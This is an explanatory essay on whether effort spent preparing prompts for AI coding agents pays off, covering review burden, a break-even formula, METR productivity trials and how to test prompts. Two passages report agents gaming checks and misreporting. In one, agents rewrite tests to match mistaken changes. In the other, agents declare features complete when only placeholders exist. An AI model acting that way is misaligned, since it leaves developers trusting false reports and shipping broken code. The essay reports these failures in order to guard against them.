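In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the developer Addy Osmani describes spending more effort after the code is written. Some of Osmani's open-source projects receive more pull requests in a day than one person could read carefully in an evening. Osmani has Claude Code or Codex sort them into ones that look safe, need work or are risky, but doesn't let the agents decide what to merge. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and reads the risky ones closely.

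Osmani also reads changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. An agent may change how a program behaves and then rewrite the test to match, so the test can pass even when the change is a mistake. In the endpoint example, an edit from `== "1"` to `== 1` would deserve more attention than most of the new code.

Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer whom Osmani describes, puts the effort into writing detailed plans before any code exists. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel and ships about 40 pull requests a day, reading almost none of the code. According to Osmani, Chen believes the quality of the plan determines how long agents can work unattended. An automated gate still checks each change before it merges, and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck.

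Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone working alone but would be dangerous for a team with an old codebase and many users. So the two developers may disagree less about method than their habits suggest, because Chen has no team that needs to understand the code, and a mistake in a solo project usually harms fewer people.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), in which researchers built large programs with agents, reports that the agents declared features complete when they had written only placeholders. One finished program passed all the agents' tests but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed the missing features, which took about another week to implement and debug. The researchers came to rely on tests from the original project, manual testing, realistic workloads and repeated review.

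### Review time grows with output

An agent can produce several versions of a change in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether to accept one. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct and a careful review takes ten minutes. A developer who reviews every attempt until one is right needs 2.5 reviews on average, or 25 minutes. If tests first reject half of the wrong attempts, the average falls to 1.75 reviews, or 17.5 minutes. These figures assume that attempts are independent and the reviewer never makes a mistake, so the actual review time is often longer.

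Company data suggest that the review burden is already growing. Osmani cites a March 2026 report by Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. Median review time rose 441.5%, and pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Faros sells software in this market, and other changes at these companies may have contributed. Still, both figures are consistent with the amount of code growing faster than people's capacity to read it.

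AI reviewers can do some of the code review, but the evidence on how reliable they are is mixed. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code, half of which was correct. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Osmani is more positive, partly because of an engineer's test of four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that high-risk changes should go through two different reviewers. However, low overlap doesn't show that the warnings were correct, and each extra tool produces more warnings to read. A warning about a particular line is still useful because a developer can check it, whereas an overall verdict that the code "looks good" offers much less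 to check.

The easiest way to limit review time is to ask for smaller changes, such as one endpoint at a time. A developer can run the type checker and existing tests first to reject bad attempts, and save careful reading for code that handles permissions, payments or personal data.

When a check fails, the most useful reply to the assistant describes the failure, such as "The response contains `"id": 1`, but the calling program expects `"1"`." If two attempts at repair fail, the results above give little reason to expect much from a third. The developer can then start again from working code, try a different model or, if the fault is in a single line, correct it by hand.

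## Calculating whether the effort pays

Preparation is worthwhile when it takes less time than the trouble it prevents. A short formula is enough to compare the two, but it is hard to estimate how much preparation raises the chance of success, because developers misjudge how much time AI saves them and researchers have barely tested the effect of prompting effort itself.

### The break-even rule

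The rule needs five quantities:

- **e** is the time spent on preparation, such as writing an example or an instruction file.
- **d** is the gain in the chance of success, so a rise from 60% to 70% is 0.10.
- **F** is the average cost of a failure, in minutes.
- **r** is the extra cost the preparation adds to each run.
- **n** is the number of times the developer will use the preparation.

Each use prevents a failure with probability d, which saves dF minutes on average, and costs r. The effort pays when

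n(dF − r) > e

Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes writing a guide to adding endpoints. The guide raises the assistant's success rate by 10 percentage points, a failure wastes 40 minutes, and the guide adds no time or expense to a run. Each use saves an average of 0.10 × 40 = 4 minutes, so the guide breaks even after five uses. If the developer will use it only once, the gain has to exceed 20/40, or 50 percentage points. Few changes to a prompt achieve that unless they supply a fact the assistant needs to succeed.

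The running cost r includes money, waiting and extra reading. The money is usually minor. Instruction files raised the cost of agent runs by about 20%, which on a $1.15 task is 23 cents, or 14 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Heavy use can make the money significant. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a Fortune report that one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

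Reading time matters more for most people. If the guide makes the assistant write longer code that takes an extra minute to review, each use saves 3 minutes instead of 4, and the developer needs seven uses to come out ahead. If the extra review takes 4 minutes, the developer never comes out ahead. The guide can also save time on runs that would have succeeded without it, for example by including a warning about slow tests.

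### What a failure costs

A single figure for F is misleading because errors that someone catches have very different consequences from errors that nobody notices until later. When someone catches an error, they spend time noticing it, explaining it and checking the repair. A missed error can corrupt data, require a search for the cause weeks later and create work for other people.

Suppose a developer catches 80% of failures, at 30 minutes each, and the remaining 20% cost 300 minutes each. Then

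F = 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 300 = 84 minutes

The missed errors are a fifth of the failures but account for 60 of the 84 minutes. With this F, the guide has by its third use saved at least the 20 minutes it takes. To do so in a single use, it needs a gain of 24 points instead of 50.

The table applies the same calculation to three kinds of code. The costs are invented for illustration, and a developer would substitute their own.

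| Kind of code | Failures caught | Cost if caught | Cost if missed | F | Uses needed to recover 20 minutes, with a 10-point gain | Gain needed for one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 100% | 10 min | None | 10 min | 20 | Impossible |
| Routine feature | 80% | 30 min | 300 min | 84 min | 3 | 24 points |
| Security-critical code | 50% | 60 min | 2,400 min | 1,230 min | 1 | 1.6 points |

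For a prototype, even perfect code would save only 10 minutes, so spending 20 minutes preparing one request would take more time than it saves. A short request followed by a correction is the better choice. For security-critical code, almost any real improvement justifies the preparation time.

That conclusion assumes that preparation prevents caught and missed errors in the same proportion as they occur, which may not be true. A syntax reference, for example, mostly prevents errors that the compiler would have caught. In the security case, a 10-point gain saves 6 minutes per use if all the prevented errors would have been caught, and 240 minutes if all would have been missed. A developer working on sensitive code therefore benefits most from spending the preparation time on rules whose violation would go unnoticed, such as which data must stay out of an export.

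The rule also shows when checking is a better use of time than prompting. In the routine case, a new test that raises the share of failures caught from 80% to 90% lowers F from 84 minutes to 57. If 30% of tasks fail, that saves about 8 minutes per task, almost as much as a 10-point gain in the success rate would save.

### How large a gain each measure needs

Rearranging the rule gives the smallest gain that justifies a given effort:

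d > (e/n + r) / F

This is often easier to use, because a developer can estimate the time and the number of uses and then judge whether the required gain is plausible. In the next table, the running cost is set to zero.

| Preparation | Time | Uses | Gain needed if F = 40 min | Gain needed if F = 84 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing fact in a request | 30 seconds | 1 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
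| Worked example for one task | 10 minutes | 1 | 25 points | 12 points |
| Detailed specification for one task | 20 minutes | 1 | 50 points | 24 points |
| Instruction file | 1 hour | 100 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Skill for a monthly job, over a year | 2 hours | 12 | 25 points | 12 points |

Adding a fact takes little time, so a developer who suspects the assistant can't find it should usually write it down. A worked example is easily worth the effort for an unfamiliar library, where examples added about 47 points compared with naming the function, but not for a familiar language, where an example added at most one point. Curated skills raised pass rates by about 17 points on specialized tasks, which is enough to justify the effort in the last column but not in the second-to-last.

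It is unclear whether the instruction file is worth the effort, because the best estimate of its effect on pass rates, 2.4 points, is above both thresholds but could easily be due to chance. The writing time should include upkeep, and n should include only the tasks done before the next major change to the model or project, since such a change can make the preparation obsolete.

### Why impressions mislead

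Most developers judge a prompt by whether it seemed to help, which is a weak test, partly because they see only one outcome. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a detailed request and gets working code doesn't find out whether one sentence would have produced the same code.

Developers also tend to rewrite a prompt just after it has failed. If an assistant randomly solves a task half the time, about half of the rewritten prompts will succeed even if the rewriting didn't help.

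The best evidence on misjudged time comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the study of maintainers' reviews. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

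| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. To adjust for that, the researchers fitted the equation

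log T = α + β·A + δ·log T₀

where T is the actual time, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and T₀ is the developer's forecast without AI. The effect on time is exp(β) − 1, which came to 19%.

Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed. Instead, they wrote prompts, waited for output (about 4% of their time), reviewed and cleaned up AI-written code (about 9%), and were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand.

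AI use was optional in the experiment, so developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore list overoptimism about AI as a likely cause of the slowdown. Working with AI may have felt faster because it took less effort, though the developers gave mixed reports about that.

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take still correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. A developer's sense of which tasks suit an assistant may therefore be more reliable than their estimate of the time saved.

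The trial tested access to AI and did not assign developers to put more or less effort into their prompts. Their training consisted of a 30-minute call on how to use Cursor, plus feedback and occasional tips by email, such as a reminder to name the relevant files. The slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, but a single case can't show whether practice was the reason. The researchers leave open the possibility that better prompting would have produced a speedup.

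### METR's 2026 update

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026 covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In METR's figures, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in completion time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
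| 47 newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR calls its newer results "a speedup of -18%" and "-4%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. For the returning developers, the estimate moved from 19% longer in the first trial to 18% shorter. The signs have caused confusion, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, describes these developers' result as essentially unchanged. Both new confidence intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes a speedup.

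METR considers the new figures unreliable because developers' own choices affected who took part and which tasks were included. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

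An experiment can miss a real saving if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for three and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer leaves those three out of the experiment to be sure of using AI on them, the measured saving is zero.

It was also hard to measure how long a task took when developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and more than these figures suggest, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

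*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analyzed the published data and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, with a maximum of 25% for any one developer. The speedup was 12% for tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour and 5% for the rest. This difference fits METR's concern, since the withheld tasks were probably ones where developers expected large savings. But it is only suggestive, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks, chose one that gave a larger difference, and didn't report uncertainty.

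TFD also roughly corrected for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown some of the largest effects. This gave a speedup of 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a high figure, so the result illustrates how much selection could matter rather than estimating the true effect.

### Self-reported savings

Self-reported gains from 2026 are much larger than the experimental results. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast, but the median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

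Estimates of time saved can overstate the value of AI because people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. A dashboard that takes an hour with AI instead of an eight-hour day by hand appears to save seven hours, but if nobody needed it, the hour spent building it was wasted.

In another study, METR had an AI model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. METR treats these as soft upper bounds because the transcripts leave out work done without AI and the model usually gave longer estimates than people did. Even an accurate figure for assisted tasks wouldn't apply to the whole day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and at normal speed for another four does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, which is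 2.5 times as fast overall.

Under the break-even rule, time saved counts only if the work was worth doing. A template that speeds up unnecessary reports doesn't justify the time spent writing it.

### Has anyone tested prompting effort?

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to write brief or detailed requests and then measured their total working time. Most large studies measure the effect of access to tools. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so other differences may explain some of the increase. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. MIT Sloan describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI tools increased coding activity much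 more than the amount of code that developers shipped.

The closest thing to a trial of prompt training is *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026), a study at the consulting firm Accenture. The researchers built a tutor that asks questions about a developer's prompt, such as what a function should do when given an empty list. Fifteen professional developers wrote prompts for three tasks, practiced with the tutor for an hour, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. The average quality score rose from 63 to 72 out of 100. Scores improved most for stating constraints (from 51 to 66) and handling errors (from 53 to 69), while clarity did not change.

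This shows that developers can quickly learn to include details they tend to forget. It doesn't show that their code improved, because the researchers scored only the prompts. GPT-4.1 scored them on the same eight criteria the tutor used, so the developers may have learned what the scorer rewards. The study also had no control group, and the second set of tasks may have been easier to describe.

Training could still be worthwhile, because a developer can use it on every later request. If an hour of practice raised the success rate by 2 percentage points and each failure wasted 84 minutes, the practice would save more time than it took after 36 tasks. Nobody has measured whether training actually saves time overall. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment outside coding in which people who were better at eliciting and checking a model's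 answers gained more from AI. The paper recommends short training for workers, but the link it found doesn't show that such training would produce the same gains.

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), four engineers programmed industrial robots on two days, working half of each day with an agent. The agent didn't make them faster, except on a task that needed very repetitive code. On the first day, the engineers had to call up prepared skills themselves and rarely used them as intended. For the second day, the researchers gave the agent a language manual, the task descriptions and an instruction file, all of which it could use without being asked. Results improved, especially compliance with the company's programming standards. But the engineers had also had eight weeks to practice, so the study can't show how much the preparation contributed.

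A much larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), may soon help. It was registered as a one-day experiment with 6,806 employees of an IT firm in India. Participants received either no AI or one of two levels of AI access. They worked from formal specifications for half the day and from transcripts of interviews with a colleague who doesn't program for the other half. Both formats contained all the information needed to pass the hidden tests. The experiment took place in August 2026, and its registry entry lists no results yet.

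The comparison should help show how much it helps to turn a loose conversation into a clear specification. It won't show the value of adding missing facts, because neither format omits any. It may also understate the value of a good specification, because the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal version.

Programmers who put less effort into prompting may also understand their code less, which completion times don't measure. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built a small web game faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Within the agent group, those who pasted the task text into the prompt or accepted edits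 automatically tended to understand less. PPC Land reports a similar trade-off among 52 engineers learning a new Python library. Those who used AI finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't.

The link between low-effort prompting and poor understanding may not be causal, because less engaged students might have done worse with any method. But if a developer doesn't understand the code, the next failure will probably take longer to fix, which raises F.

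### Testing a prompt or file on real tasks

A developer who wants to measure d directly can run the same tasks with and without the prompt or file:

1. **Collect finished tasks.** Past pull requests with good tests work well. The agent starts from the code as it was before the change and must not have access to the later history, which contains the answer.
2. **Fix the scoring first.** The developer decides what counts as success before seeing any results, and ideally doesn't know which version produced the code when judging anything the tests don't cover.
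3. **Change one thing.** Both versions use the same model, harness and settings, and each run starts in a new session. Alternating between the two versions keeps a provider's update from affecting only one of them.
4. **Record costs as well as passes.** This includes token charges, waiting, and the minutes a person spends reviewing and repairing the result. A timer is better than an estimate at the end of the day.
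5. **Compare results task by task.** A difference in the overall pass rate can come from just a few tasks.

The test can't detect an improvement on tasks that the agent already passes every time, and Khatri recommends screening for borderline tasks, which the agent passes only sometimes. Each agent needs its own screening, because six of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted were borderline for only one of them.

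Screening for borderline tasks has two drawbacks. It excludes tasks that an agent always fails because it lacks a fact, even though supplying the fact could fix the failure. Those tasks belong in a test of added information. Screening also exaggerates the everyday gain. If a prompt adds 20 points on borderline tasks and nothing on others, and 30% of ordinary tasks are borderline, the gain to use in the break-even rule is 6 points.

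Suppose a team tests an instruction file on 20 tasks and gets these results:

| Without the file | With the file | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 10 |
| Fail | Pass | 4 |
| Pass | Fail | 1 |
| Fail | Fail | 5 |

The pass rate rises from 55% to 70%, but only five tasks changed result, four from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. If the file had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. The smallest result that would meet the conventional 5% threshold is six changed tasks, all in the same direction.

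### How many tasks a test needs

To compare pass rates on two separate groups of tasks, the standard approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of tasks in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing pass rates of 50% and 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 = 384 tasks per group, or about 400 with a small allowance for runs that crash. Halving the difference to 5 points raises the number to about 1,560.

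Running both versions on the same tasks needs fewer. If c is the share of tasks whose result changes between the two versions, and d is again the gain, the number of tasks is roughly

n = 7.84 × c / d²

Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 157 tasks if 20% of tasks change result. If between 15% and 25% change, the range is 118 to 196, close to the 120 to 200 that Khatri estimated by simulation. Pairing helps because most tasks give the same result either way, which removes much of the noise. If each task's two results were unrelated, half of the tasks would change and the number needed would return to about 392.

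Repeating each task is a partial substitute for adding more tasks. In the simulation with 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. This is evidence against Khatri's conclusion that repeats barely help, though 58% is still short of 80%. More repeats also can't show whether a prompt works on kinds of tasks that the test left out.

Even very large trials can be imprecise because developers differ so much in output. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments with 4,867 developers, some of whom received an older code-completion tool. Access increased output by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

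### What a small team can learn

Few teams have 150 suitable tasks, and building them would take far longer than writing most prompts. A small team can still detect a large effect on a specific mistake. Suppose an assistant returns the identifier as a number in all five runs of the endpoint task, and as a string in all five runs after the developer adds a rule. If the rule had no effect, a split that extreme would occur less than 1% of the time. This shows that the rule works for that task, but not that it improves the code in general.

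The time and tokens each run uses are also worth recording, since every run provides a measurement even when the pass rate doesn't change. If a new instruction file makes runs 20% more expensive and no known mistake disappears, the team has a reason to shorten the file without waiting for a statistically significant result.

Before writing a new instruction, a developer can use a log of failures to estimate the most it could save. For each task, the log records whether the first result was right, how long the repair took and what would have prevented the error. Suppose that 12 of 40 tasks failed, three of them because of the same unstated rule. Writing down that rule could have prevented at most three failures, raising the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. If repairs take 84 minutes on average, the rule would save at most about 6 minutes per task, so the 20 minutes spent writing it could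 be recovered by the fourth similar task. Recovering the time spent on a two-hour rewrite of the whole instruction file, aimed at the same three failures, could take 20 tasks.
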